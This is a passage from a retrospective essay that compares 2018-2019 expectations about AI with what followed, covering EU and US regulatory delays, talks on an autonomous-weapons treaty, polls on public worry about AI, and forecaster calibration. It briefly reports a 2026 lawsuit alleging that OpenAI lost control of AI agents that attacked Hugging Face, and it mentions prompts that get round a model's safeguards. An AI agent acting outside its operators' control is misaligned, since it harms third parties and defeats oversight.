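Both documents focused on deliberate misuse. The 2018 report deliberately left out accidents, unemployment and races between companies, and the GPT-2 announcement listed better dialogue agents among the benefits. Neither mentions people becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The 2018 report came close when it predicted that chatbots would win people's trust through long conversations, but it presented this as a way to commit fraud. By 2025 parents had sued Character.AI and OpenAI, alleging that chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides. Lawsuits do not establish how common such harm is or what caused it.

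The lists also left out schools. Students used chatbots to write their essays, and teachers turned to detection software. One company founder told Dark Reading that this software often accused students falsely. In August 2019, OpenAI had published the reason to expect such mistakes, but it was concerned with propagandists.

A third omission is harm that no person intended. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an attack its agents made on Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face hosts AI models, and in 2019 it decided not to release a large GPT-2 model of its own.

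## When was AI expected to be regulated, and when was it?

Many people who warned about AI in 2018 and 2019 also wanted governments to regulate it, and some officials promised to do so within months. The European Union (EU) passed a broad AI law, but the first draft came more than a year late. The US Congress had passed no general AI law by the end of 2025. In 2018, campaigners hoped that a treaty on autonomous weapons could be finished within a year, but by late 2026 governments had not agreed to negotiate one.

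### Promises, demands and forecasts

Policy forecasts from those years that give both a number and a date are hard to find. One is Anthony (2018), *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge not to*, a Metaculus question about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The question opened on 18 July 2018, the day the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published such a pledge. The 96 forecasters' combined answer was 6.23 companies, but by November only two had pledged.

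Most other expectations about regulation were promises, plans or demands rather than forecasts. A politician who promises a law has some control over whether it appears, and may name an early date to put pressure on colleagues. A campaigner who asks for a treaty next year may privately think ten years more likely. A missed date therefore shows that the promise was broken or the demand refused, but not that the speaker was wrong about the odds. These statements can't be given Brier scores, so the grades below are the author's own and compare the promised date with the actual one. A listener who took a promise at face value did make a forecast, though, and one who gave a 90% chance to a promise that then failed would have a Brier score of 0.81.

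### The EU's hundred days

In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for president of the European Commission, promised in *A Union that strives for more* (von der Leyen, 2019) to "put forward legislation" on "the human and ethical implications of Artificial Intelligence" in her first 100 days. She could promise only a draft, because the Commission drafts EU laws but the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must agree to them.

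*#EUinTwo* (2020), a briefing from the public relations firm FleishmanHillard, reported that industry, the Commission's own departments and even some of the new commissioners had not expected such a fast timetable. Officials then began to talk about a "legislative initiative", and later about a White Paper, which is a discussion document.

The Commission took office on 1 December 2019, according to the European Commission's *A Union that strives for more* (2020), and published its White Paper 80 days later, on 19 February 2020. Kayser-Bril pointed out in *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule* that the White Paper contained no regulation. The Commission nevertheless wrote in its review of the 100 days that it had "delivered on its commitments". The draft law came on 21 April 2021, according to the Austrian regulator RTR's history of the law. This was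 507 days after the Commission took office and about 13 months after the deadline. In the memorandum attached to the draft, the Commission again claimed success, writing that it delivered on von der Leyen's commitment.

The Commission's procedures already gave reason to doubt the pledge in 2019. Its guidelines called for a 12-week public consultation before a major proposal, which would leave only 16 of the 100 days for everything else. Officials could have started consulting before December, but the consultation on AI began only with the White Paper. The pandemic lengthened the consultation but did not cause the missed deadline, because the Commission had already settled for a White Paper in February 2020.

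Von der Leyen made three other promises of legislation within 100 days, which gives a small but complete set to compare.

| Promised law | Date of the Commission's proposal | Day |
|---|---|---|
| European Climate Law | 4 March 2020 | 94 |
| Fair minimum wages | 28 October 2020 | 332 |
| Binding pay transparency | 4 March 2021 | 459 |
| Artificial intelligence | 21 April 2021 | 507 |

She kept one of the four promises. The climate law was short and mostly turned a 2050 target that EU leaders had already endorsed into a binding one. The AI law took longest, perhaps because nobody had written one like it before and the Commission had to decide what counted as AI.

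### From the expert group's advice to the AI Act

A month before von der Leyen's pledge, 52 experts from industry, universities and campaign groups advised the Commission on AI policy. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) came out on 26 June. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by an organization whose founders sat in the group, highlights the advice to ban mass scoring of individuals, avoid unjustified tracking by face or other bodily features, and base new rules on risk. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the report made 33 recommendations, including that AI systems should disclose that they are not human.

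Ní Cheallacháin reports in *An EU Approach to AI* that the group preferred general principles and warned against "prescriptive regulation". The group did not ask for the kind of law that the EU eventually passed, so someone who read its advice as a forecast would have been right about much of the law's content but wrong about its form.

The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* describes the 2021 draft, which sorted uses of AI by risk, banned the riskiest and set requirements for a high-risk group. Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

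A forecaster in 2019 could have estimated when the AI Act would enter into force from the EU's previous big digital law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on privacy. The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012 and it entered into force in May 2016, four years and four months later. Adding the same gap to von der Leyen's deadline of 10 March 2020 for an AI proposal gives July 2024, within a month of the actual date. This was partly luck, because the proposal came about 13 months late and the institutions then took about 13 months less than they had with the GDPR.

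Entry into force did not mean that companies had to obey all of the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows the bans applying from February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models from August 2025 and most other rules from August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems were to come in August 2026 and August 2027. In mid-2026 the EU amended the law and moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. (The timeline dates the adoption to 29 May, while Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, puts the Parliament's vote in June.)

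The postponement was partly due to late technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, so the standards set out in practice what companies have to do. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, 18 months after the original deadline, and the rest were still unfinished.

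Raposo, who thinks the law's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, complains that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". That fairly describes the new dates, but the amendment also added some prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026. If the EU keeps to its revised timetable, the whole law will apply nine years after von der Leyen's pledge.

### The United States

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859 on 11 February 2019, mainly to keep the United States ahead in AI. The order also gave the White House budget office 180 days to tell federal agencies how to approach regulating AI. The office issued its final memo on 17 November 2020, 645 days after the order, and told agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hold the technology back.

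The Algorithmic Accountability Act, introduced in Congress in April 2019, would have made large companies check whether the software they used for important decisions was inaccurate or biased. It never came to a vote, and its sponsors introduced new versions in 2022 and 2023. They gave no date by which they expected regulation, and most bills in Congress fail, so we can learn little from the bill's failure about how well anyone forecast AI policy.

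The driverless-car bills looked much more likely to pass. The House of Representatives approved one in September 2017 without a recorded vote, and a Senate committee approved a similar one the next month. The House bill would have let each manufacturer put up to 100,000 cars a year on the road without meeting safety standards written for human drivers. Some senators thought the safety provisions too weak, and both bills expired when that Congress ended in early January 2019. By the end of 2025 there was still no such federal law, though driverless taxis had spread under state rules.

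ACM SIGAI's *Bias, Ethics, and Policy*, a collection of posts for AI researchers, describes Senator Charles Schumer's November 2019 plan for a new agency that would spend $100 billion over five years on basic AI research. In 2022, Congress created a technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation and authorized $20 billion for it, to cover AI and several other technologies.

City councils acted fastest. A San Francisco supervisor proposed a ban on the use of face recognition by the police and other city departments in January 2019, and the city passed it in May. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, passed bans that summer, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, did so in 2020. New Orleans also adopted a ban in 2020 but loosened it in 2022.

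Colorado passed a law in May 2024 on AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, similar to what the sponsors of the Algorithmic Accountability Act had wanted. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to June 2026. A California law from September 2025 requires the developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. That December, New York's governor signed a comparable law, and Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

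Federal rules have depended mostly on who is president. Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, though, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes.

By the mid-2020s people were putting numbers on this question. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, bet that Congress would pass major AI regulation by 10 January 2025. He stood to win $400 or lose $800, so the bet made sense for him only if he put the chance above

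800 / (800 + 400) ≈ 67%

Congress passed no broad AI law by the forecast's deadline, but a law on any one of several subjects, such as privacy, could have met the forecast's terms. If no law did, a 67% forecast scores 0.44.

Forecasters a year later were much more sceptical. In early December 2025, the consensus on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 1% chance of substantive federal AI regulation before the new year. That forecast was easy, because the year had less than four weeks left. To count, a law had to explicitly regulate AI systems or their development, and the forecasters seem to have thought that the Take It Down Act didn't qualify.

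### A treaty on autonomous weapons

The clearest international expectation concerned lethal autonomous weapons. Governments had been discussing them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In August 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) supported a proposal to begin negotiating a binding agreement in 2019. It asked for at least four weeks of meetings that year, "so that the negotiations could be concluded within one year". *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots*, a Voice of America report carried by PTV News, described the proposed mandate as one to reach an agreement by the end of 2019.

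The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call to negotiate a new treaty* reports that most of the 88 states at the meeting proposed starting treaty negotiations in 2019. But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision, and Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed any new measure. The talks ended with a recommendation to keep discussing options. In November, Russia alone got the next year's meetings cut from ten days to seven, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018).

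Talks on autonomous weapons in December 2021 failed to reach an agreement, and Fortune (2021) quoted a campaigner who wanted the 60 or so countries in favour of a ban to start a separate process where nobody could block them. In 2023, according to the United Nations (2025), the governments asked their experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would be binding. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross called that year for a new treaty by 2026.

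The 2026 talks ended on 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations, but the effort failed. According to the story, Guterres's deadline was for launching negotiations, not for finishing a treaty, but neither happened in time. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a binding deal. Campaigners called it a watered-down mandate.

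Human Rights Watch's one-year timetable was less naive than it now looks, because a campaign it had helped to lead won a ban on landmines almost as quickly. In October 1996 Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate outside the Geneva convention, and 14 months later more than 120 of them signed a treaty. The drawback was that the United States, Russia and China never joined. Their agreement matters most for weapons that run on AI, which may explain why governments kept returning to a forum where any of them can block a decision.

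Forecasters have been far more cautious than campaigners. Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) opened in November 2021, and its 48 forecasters give a 5% chance that the US will sign before 2031. The latest talks make that estimate look reasonable, or even slightly high.

Non-binding agreements came much faster. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles on AI in May 2019, eight months after its expert group first met. The European Parliament (2024) lists similar texts from UNESCO in 2021 and the G7 in 2023. It also lists a convention that the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024, which is binding on the countries that ratify it. The OECD principles had some effect on binding law too, as the AI Act's definition of an AI system is very close to the OECD's.

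### What was expected and what happened

| Expected event | Who expected it, and when | Expected date | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft EU law on AI | Von der Leyen, July 2019 | March 2020 | April 2021 | 13 months too early |
| EU technical standards for high-risk AI | European Commission, May 2023 | April 2025 | First one in October 2026 | At least 18 months too early |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | AI Act, 2024 | August 2026 and August 2027 | Now due December 2027 and August 2028 | At least 16 and 12 months too early |
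| Guidance to US agencies | Executive order, February 2019 | August 2019 | November 2020 | 15 months too early |
| US law on algorithmic decisions | Algorithmic Accountability Act, April 2019 | None given | Not passed by the end of 2025 | Cannot be graded |
| US law on driverless cars | House of Representatives, September 2017 | Before the bill expired in January 2019 | Not passed by the end of 2025 | At least seven years too early |
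| Negotiations on autonomous weapons | Most states at the 2018 talks | 2019 | Not begun by November 2026 | At least seven years too early |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Guterres, 2023 | 2026 | Possible accord to be worked out by 2028 | Too early |
| Company pledges against autonomous weapons | Metaculus forecasters, July 2018 | About six of ten companies by November 2018 | Two | About four companies too many |

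For the driverless-car bill and the weapons negotiations, the expected date is the date by which supporters wanted action, though many of them may have doubted they would get it.

### Does law just take longer than its sponsors say?

Every dated event in the table happened later than its sponsors had said it would, or has not happened yet. The table exaggerates the pattern, because missed deadlines get more comment than met ones. Von der Leyen's four 100-day laws are a fairer test, because she chose them before anyone knew which would be late. Three were late, by 232 to 407 days.

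Delays varied too much for a forecaster to add a standard one. The EU draft took five times as long as promised, the US guidance 3.6 times and the first technical standard 1.8 times. Delay seems to depend on how many people can block a decision. San Francisco needed a majority of one board and took under four months. An EU law needs the approval of Parliament and enough of the national governments, and the AI Act took a little over three years from draft to law. In the United States, a bill must pass committees and both chambers and survive a possible veto by the president. In Geneva, any of 128 countries can block a decision, and they have agreed on nothing binding in a decade. These cases fit the pattern, but there are only a handful of them, and the pattern was noticed afterwards.

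Sponsors also tend to promise only the step they control and let listeners believe they have promised more. Kayser-Bril wrote that von der Leyen planned to "regulate Artificial Intelligence" within 100 days, but she had promised only to propose legislation in that time. The proposal came 13 months after the deadline, and the law itself more than four years after it.

### Or does law follow shocks?

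The other common explanation is that governments act when something frightens them. The obvious example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. If it had been the main cause of AI law, lawmaking should have begun after its release, and governments that felt the same shock should have responded in similar ways.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT was released. Even without ChatGPT, the Act would have entered into force by August 2025 if it had moved at the pace of the GDPR. ChatGPT reached Europe and the United States in the same week, but only the EU already had a bill well under way. A year and eight months later, the EU had a law and Congress had not passed one.

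ChatGPT's release explains the content of the AI Act better than its timing. The 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and Parliament and the Council added one. ChatGPT was only part of the reason, since the Council's drafts had mentioned general-purpose AI from late 2021, and France proposed obligations for it in the spring of 2022. The new chapter probably didn't speed up the law's passage. In November 2023, weeks before the final deal, France, Germany and Italy objected to strict rules for these models, and the whole law briefly seemed in danger.

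Shocks did produce quick action where a government could act without a legislature. Biden's executive order and the G7 principles both came within a year of ChatGPT, though the order lasted only 15 months. The police killing of George Floyd in May 2020 had a similar effect on face recognition. Boston passed its ban within weeks, and IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or paused sales to the police. The weapons talks are the hardest case for the theory. Activists cited by ABC News say that armed drones that can strike targets on their own have already been deployed in a few conflicts, but this has not produced a treaty.

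So a forecaster should probably have expected legislation to move at its usual pace, with some chance that an event would change what the law covered. That approach would have worked well for the EU. It would also have given Congress a low probability of regulating AI in any given year, including 2023, when Hammond's view was most popular.

### Do the laws cover the systems people had in mind?

The people who wanted AI rules in 2019 were mostly thinking of software that judges people, such as face recognition in the street, citizen scoring and programs that sift job applications. The AI Act deals with these directly. According to Gulf Times, it bans scraping the internet to build face databases and detecting emotions at work or in schools. It classes software for hiring, lending and policing as high-risk.

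The law's ban on scoring people is narrower than the one the expert group recommended in 2019, which would have covered mass scoring of individuals. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the law bans a system only if it meets several conditions at once, including that it evaluates people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal traits. Lawmakers were thinking of China's plan to rate its citizens. Most scoring that Europeans encounter, such as credit scores and checks for benefit fraud, is legal under the high-risk rules.

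The EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The chapter on general-purpose models, which nobody had proposed in 2019, has applied since August 2025. Colorado's lawmakers also postponed rules on automated decisions, the kind people were asking for in 2019. In both places, protections against the older concerns have taken longer to arrive than those against the newer ones, partly because judging whether software is fair to job applicants requires detailed standards, while governments can ask a short list of AI companies to publish documents.

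The AI Act's structure is also dated because it classifies systems as high-risk according to their maker's intended purpose. This suits a program that ranks job applicants, but a language model has no single purpose. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* describes another problem: users can write prompts that get round the safeguards a company installed to meet its legal duties. The separate chapter on general-purpose models is meant to fix this by regulating models according to their capabilities. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked for technical standards for these models and was relying on a voluntary code of practice.

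A separate rule addresses the worry raised by GPT-2, that machine-written text could pass as human. Providers must mark what their systems generate so that software can recognize it as artificial, though this is hard to do reliably for text. For systems already on the market in August 2026, that duty began on 2 December 2026, almost eight years after OpenAI held back GPT-2. The expert group also wanted governments to monitor and restrict autonomous weapons, but the law does not cover them because it exempts AI made only for military use.

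## Did anyone foresee how much AI risk would worry the public?

People made many forecasts about AI in 2018 and 2019, but few about how the public would feel about it. The most explicit of these came from the blogger Scott Alexander. He expected AI safety, the concern that AI could do serious harm by accident or by escaping human control, to get about as much public attention in February 2023 as in February 2018. Judging by the available polling, his forecast was about right for that date but no longer held within six months.

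### What Americans worried about in 2018

The June 2018 poll in which Americans gave such early dates for HLMI also asked about dangers. Each respondent rated five problems, drawn at random from a list of 13, on how likely each was to affect many people within ten years and how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage it (Zhang and Dafoe 2019, *Artificial Intelligence*).

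Surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and data privacy ranked highest. Respondents thought a middle group, including biased hiring software, unemployment and AI that acts against its users' values, was about 7% less likely. Critical failures of AI systems were in the lowest group, although Zhang and Dafoe had described them as accidents that could kill at least a tenth of humanity. Respondents seem to have given lower ratings to dangers they thought improbable. Zhang and Dafoe note that the media were covering the top four heavily at the time.

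The same respondents compared AI with 14 other global risks, such as natural disasters and weapons of mass destruction. They rated harmful consequences of AI among the less likely and less damaging. The ranking is probably more informative than the probabilities, because the average answers, taken literally, imply that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within ten years, each seriously affecting at least a tenth of the world's people.

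In 2018, Americans were already uneasy about more advanced AI. They supported developing AI by 41% to 22%, but HLMI by only 31% to 27%. In the long run, 34% expected HLMI to harm humanity, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", while 26% expected it to do good. More than eight in ten agreed that AI and robots need careful management. Yet people ranked AI low among the world's dangers, even though they expected HLMI soon.

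### What the experts expected

Researchers were more hopeful than the public. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked them to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median chance of the worst outcome was 2%, down from 5% in 2016. The medians for the other four barely moved, and the average answer became slightly more favourable, though that change could be due to chance (p = 0.08). When Grace's team asked again in 2023, the median for the worst outcome was back at 5%.

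The researchers' 2% and the public's 12% measure different things. The 2% is the median probability that researchers gave to extinction, while the 12% is the share of people who picked extinction as the outcome they expected. A researcher who gave extinction a 10% chance would have picked something else if allowed only one answer. A minority of researchers were also more worried than the median suggests, since the average probability in 2016 was 9%.

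In the summer of 2018, the Pew Research Center and Elon University canvassed a broader group of 979 technologists, executives, academics and activists. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger, 2018) reports that 63% thought most people would be better off in 2030 and 37% thought they would not. The sample was not scientific, and nobody will be able to grade the answers cleanly, because the question combines a forecast about well-being with a claim about its cause.

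These experts' worries have held up better than the percentages. They mentioned lost jobs, abuse of data, cybercrime, autonomous weapons and people losing the ability to think for themselves. The writer Judith Donath predicted that by 2030 people would consider a "bot confidant" essential to their psychological well-being, and that companies would use these bots to sell things. Her prediction is much closer to the later disputes over chatbot companions than anything in OpenAI's list of misuses. But the experts had been asked what AI would do to people, and hardly any discussed how the public would react.

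### Two bloggers' forecasts of attention

Alexander published his forecasts in February 2018 in the Slate Star Codex post *Five More Years*, to be graded on 15 February 2023. He expected "various spectacular achievements" in AI but thought nobody would be willing to see any wider meaning in them. He wrote that if AI could produce images or stories on request, everyone would agree that this was totally different from real art. He gave a 50% chance that AI risk would feel more widely accepted as a field, a 40% chance that acceptance would feel about the same and a 10% chance that it would feel lower.

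Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, answered most of the same questions that month, giving 60%, 30% and 10%. He also expected a different kind of scepticism, in which people who denied that AI was approaching human intelligence would point to its silly mistakes, and few would argue about whether a task such as translation was a good test of understanding.

The field did become more accepted. In the researcher surveys, which asked the same question each time, the share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, Alexander's 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and McCluskey's 60% gets 0.16. The table lists all their AI forecasts, with outcomes judged by the author.

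| Forecast for February 2023 | Alexander | McCluskey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can hail a driverless car in at least one US city | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| The same in five of the ten largest US cities | 30% | 40% | No |
| Driverless trucks have replaced 5% of US truck drivers | 10% | 60% | No |
| Anyone can buy a driverless car for under $100,000 | 30% | 60% | No |
| AI beats a top StarCraft player | 70% | 70% | Disputed |
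| MIRI, an AI safety institute, still exists | 80% | 90% | Yes |
| AI risk more widely accepted as a field | 50% | 60% | Yes |

Excluding the StarCraft forecast, on which they gave the same answer, Alexander's average score is 0.09 and McCluskey's is 0.18. McCluskey reached the same conclusion in Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (2023), writing that he had done much worse than Alexander on trucks and car sales and about the same on the rest. He was closer to right about public reactions, but his vehicle forecasts were much too early, so doing well on one kind of AI forecast did not mean doing well on the other.

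The forecast that nobody would draw wider conclusions is harder to grade. It fits the researchers, whose predicted date for HLMI had hardly moved by the summer of 2022, but not the Metaculus users, who had brought theirs sharply forward that spring. McCluskey better predicted the form that scepticism would take. By 2023 Alexander himself was forecasting whether Gary Marcus would still be able to catch the best models making "ridiculous errors".

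Alexander had also given himself an 80% chance of completely missing the most important trend of the five years.

### When the worry rose

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans the same question, in the same words: whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The 2026 figures come from Roser (2026), *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*.

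| Pew survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the change came in the eight months after December 2022. Alexander's deadline fell within that period, just before the events that most obviously raised attention. On 22 March 2023, five weeks after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute called on laboratories in an open letter to pause training the most powerful models for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war in a one-sentence statement they signed. In November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration.

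His forecast of unchanged attention therefore looks good only because he chose a five-year period. The same prediction for six years would have been badly wrong. Pew's surveys began in 2021, so they cannot show whether worry had already grown since 2018, but the lack of change between the first two is consistent with what he expected.

Governments then gave less attention to AI safety. The hosts of the later summits dropped "safety" from the title, with Paris holding an "Action" summit in 2025 and New Delhi an "Impact" summit in 2026. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration in Paris. Over the same years, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed.

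### How the wording changes the answer

The 2018 and 2026 polls are not directly comparable. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2018 survey by Northeastern University and Gallup in which 77% of Americans expected AI to have a mostly or very positive effect on how people live and work, and 23% expected a negative one. In the 2026 Gallup survey in Roser's comparison, only 9% gave a positive view.

Much of the apparent shift comes from the answer options. The 2018 figures add up to 100%, which leaves nobody in the middle, while the recent Gallup and Pew surveys offer a middle answer that many people choose. If Pew removed its middle option and everyone who had chosen it moved to the worried side, 89% would be negative and 9% positive. If they all moved to the other side, 52% would be negative and 46% positive. Even 46% is well below the 77% who were positive in 2018, so opinion has probably soured, but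 these surveys cannot show by how much.

In all five recent high-quality surveys that Roser looked at, more Americans were negative about AI than positive. The surveys worded their questions differently, so their agreement is better evidence than any single percentage.

Questions about extinction vary even more. Roser also reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The 12% who chose the worst outcome in 2018 were saying what they expected. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may be "somewhat concerned" without expecting it, so the gap between 12% and 73% doesn't measure how far opinion moved.

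### Worry, attention and votes

The share of Americans who told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in August 2023 and 47% in June 2025. The worried share jumped in the first of those periods but did not rise further in the second.

That may have begun to change in 2026. In a September poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, 2026, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*). Later that month, the AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence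 is developing too fast*).

The eight-in-ten figure is weak evidence of a strong political demand, because respondents could call as many goals important as they liked. They rated protecting workers about as highly, and most also gave high importance to economic growth and the environment. The 2018 respondents had likewise rated all 13 problems between somewhat and very important. Questions like these measure whether people approve of a goal, and voting priorities show up only when people must choose between goals or candidates.

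There is much less evidence on whether worry about AI affects how people vote. Ortutay and Sanders write that data centers had become prominent in major races before the midterm elections. None of the 13 problems in the 2018 poll concerned data centers or electricity, so the poll missed the issue through which AI entered many campaigns. A voter can also oppose a data center because of electricity bills without worrying about AI. And neither party was an obvious choice for worried voters. On AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

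Only one forecasting question with a target date is about AI's importance as a political issue. In 2023 Alexander gave a 60% chance that AI would be a smaller political issue than abortion in 2028, while McCluskey gave a 55% chance that it would be a bigger one. The outcome is not yet known.

### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Part of the rise in public worry was predictable from the 2018 poll. Americans liked AI when they thought of translation and disease diagnosis, but liked it much less when they imagined machines that could do nearly every job. Anyone who expected AI to start looking more like those machines had reason to expect public opinion to worsen. Zhang and Dafoe expected the public to gain influence over AI policy, as it had over immigration and climate policy, although they gave no date.

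The trigger was harder to foresee. Forecasters could have guessed that prominent people would publish warnings, because the Future of Life Institute had been organizing such letters since 2015. But the evidence in 2018 suggested that warnings alone would do little. Zhang and Dafoe showed some respondents a short news article about an AI arms race with China, with one version quoting Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war and another quoting Stephen Hawking on the danger to civilization. The Musk article made people somewhat less keen on military investment, and the Hawking article had no detectable effect.

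ChatGPT's release did not alarm people immediately either. Pew carried out its December 2022 survey about two weeks after the release, and worry had risen by one point in a year. The jump came over the following months, when millions of people tried chatbots, OpenAI released GPT-4 and the letters made the news. No poll separates the effects of these events. To foresee the jump, a forecaster in 2018 would have needed to predict a chatbot that ordinary people wanted to use, which hardly anybody was asking about, and that its makers would publicly warn that AI might kill everyone.

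The 2018 data were misleading about which party would worry more. Democrats then supported AI more than Republicans did, after adjusting for age, income and other differences. By September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may explain some of the reversal, since voters often form views on a new subject by siding with politicians they like and against those they dislike.

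Data on people's experience with technology was misleading in the same way. In 2018, 58% of people who had done some programming supported developing AI, compared with 31% of those who had not, which suggested that opinion would improve as more people used AI. Instead, opinion worsened as use grew. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Pew poll in which Americans held mostly negative views of AI while using it more than ever. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup found more fear for the future in wealthy countries with many daily users. Programmers in 2018 had chosen to work with computers, so their enthusiasm was a poor guide to how everyone else would feel once AI affected their jobs and their children's homework.

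## Which errors did later forecasters repeat, and how should a forecast made today be adjusted?

AI forecasters after 2019 could see how the earlier forecasts were turning out, but they still repeated several of the mistakes. Their dates for language and mathematics were mostly too late, and their ranges were too narrow. Other errors changed direction from year to year, so they would have been hard to correct for in advance. The record supports widening the range around a forecast more than moving the forecast earlier or later.

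### The 2016 questions, asked again in 2022

In the summer of 2022, Grace's team asked researchers about the same 32 milestones in the same words. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of them by early 2023. All nine came sooner than the respondents had forecast, and eight came before the date by which the respondents had given them a 10% chance.

The count of nine is weaker evidence of error than it sounds, because the forecasts were only months old and any milestone that AI had reached by then was bound to beat its date. The eight that arrived before their 10% dates are stronger evidence. If the respondents had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever have arrived that early.

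AI had reached three of the nine milestones before the survey began. A program beat professionals at poker in 2019, but the respondents gave that milestone an even chance of being reached by 2027. Other programs wrote simple Python code and grouped unfamiliar images in 2021, but the respondents said 2025 for both. Perhaps people distrusted questions about things AI had already done. Alexander thought this could not be the full explanation, because ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months after the survey closed, and the respondents had expected those to take four to ten years. But a single product reached all five, so they are closer to one surprise than to five.

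He suspects that forecasters follow Platt's Law, the habit of predicting the same number of years ahead whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast dates moved later by a median of three years. That is halfway between no change, as expected if forecasters kept to the same year, and the six years expected if they always predicted the same wait.

As with the dates for human-level AI, a forecast date should move somewhat later when a task stays undone. The 2016 respondents gave AI a 10% chance of writing a Top 40 song within five years, 50% within ten and 90% within 20. If straight lines join those points, 18% of the probability falls in the first six years. If AI has not written one by then, the new even-odds date is where the old curve reaches 59% (18% plus half of the remaining 82%), about 12¼ years after 2016. A well-calibrated forecaster would have moved the date just over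 two years later, while the actual forecast moved three years later.

In Alexander's table, the dates slid by a median of two years for the 23 tasks he lists as undone, about what the passing of time justifies, and by five years for the nine he lists as done. The researchers were furthest behind on tasks AI had just learned or was about to learn, which suggests that many of them did not know what the newest systems could do.

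The later forecasters' largest revisions were in the right direction. They moved the date for the Putnam competition from 2051 to 2027, and AI solved the paper in December 2025. They moved the date for journal theorems from 2066 to 2037, still about a decade too late for the proving half of the task. But they moved the 5 km race from 2026, which was on time, to 2032, six years too late.

### Test scores from 2021 to 2025

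Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated scores on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, and superforecasters on the site Hypermind were the furthest off. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

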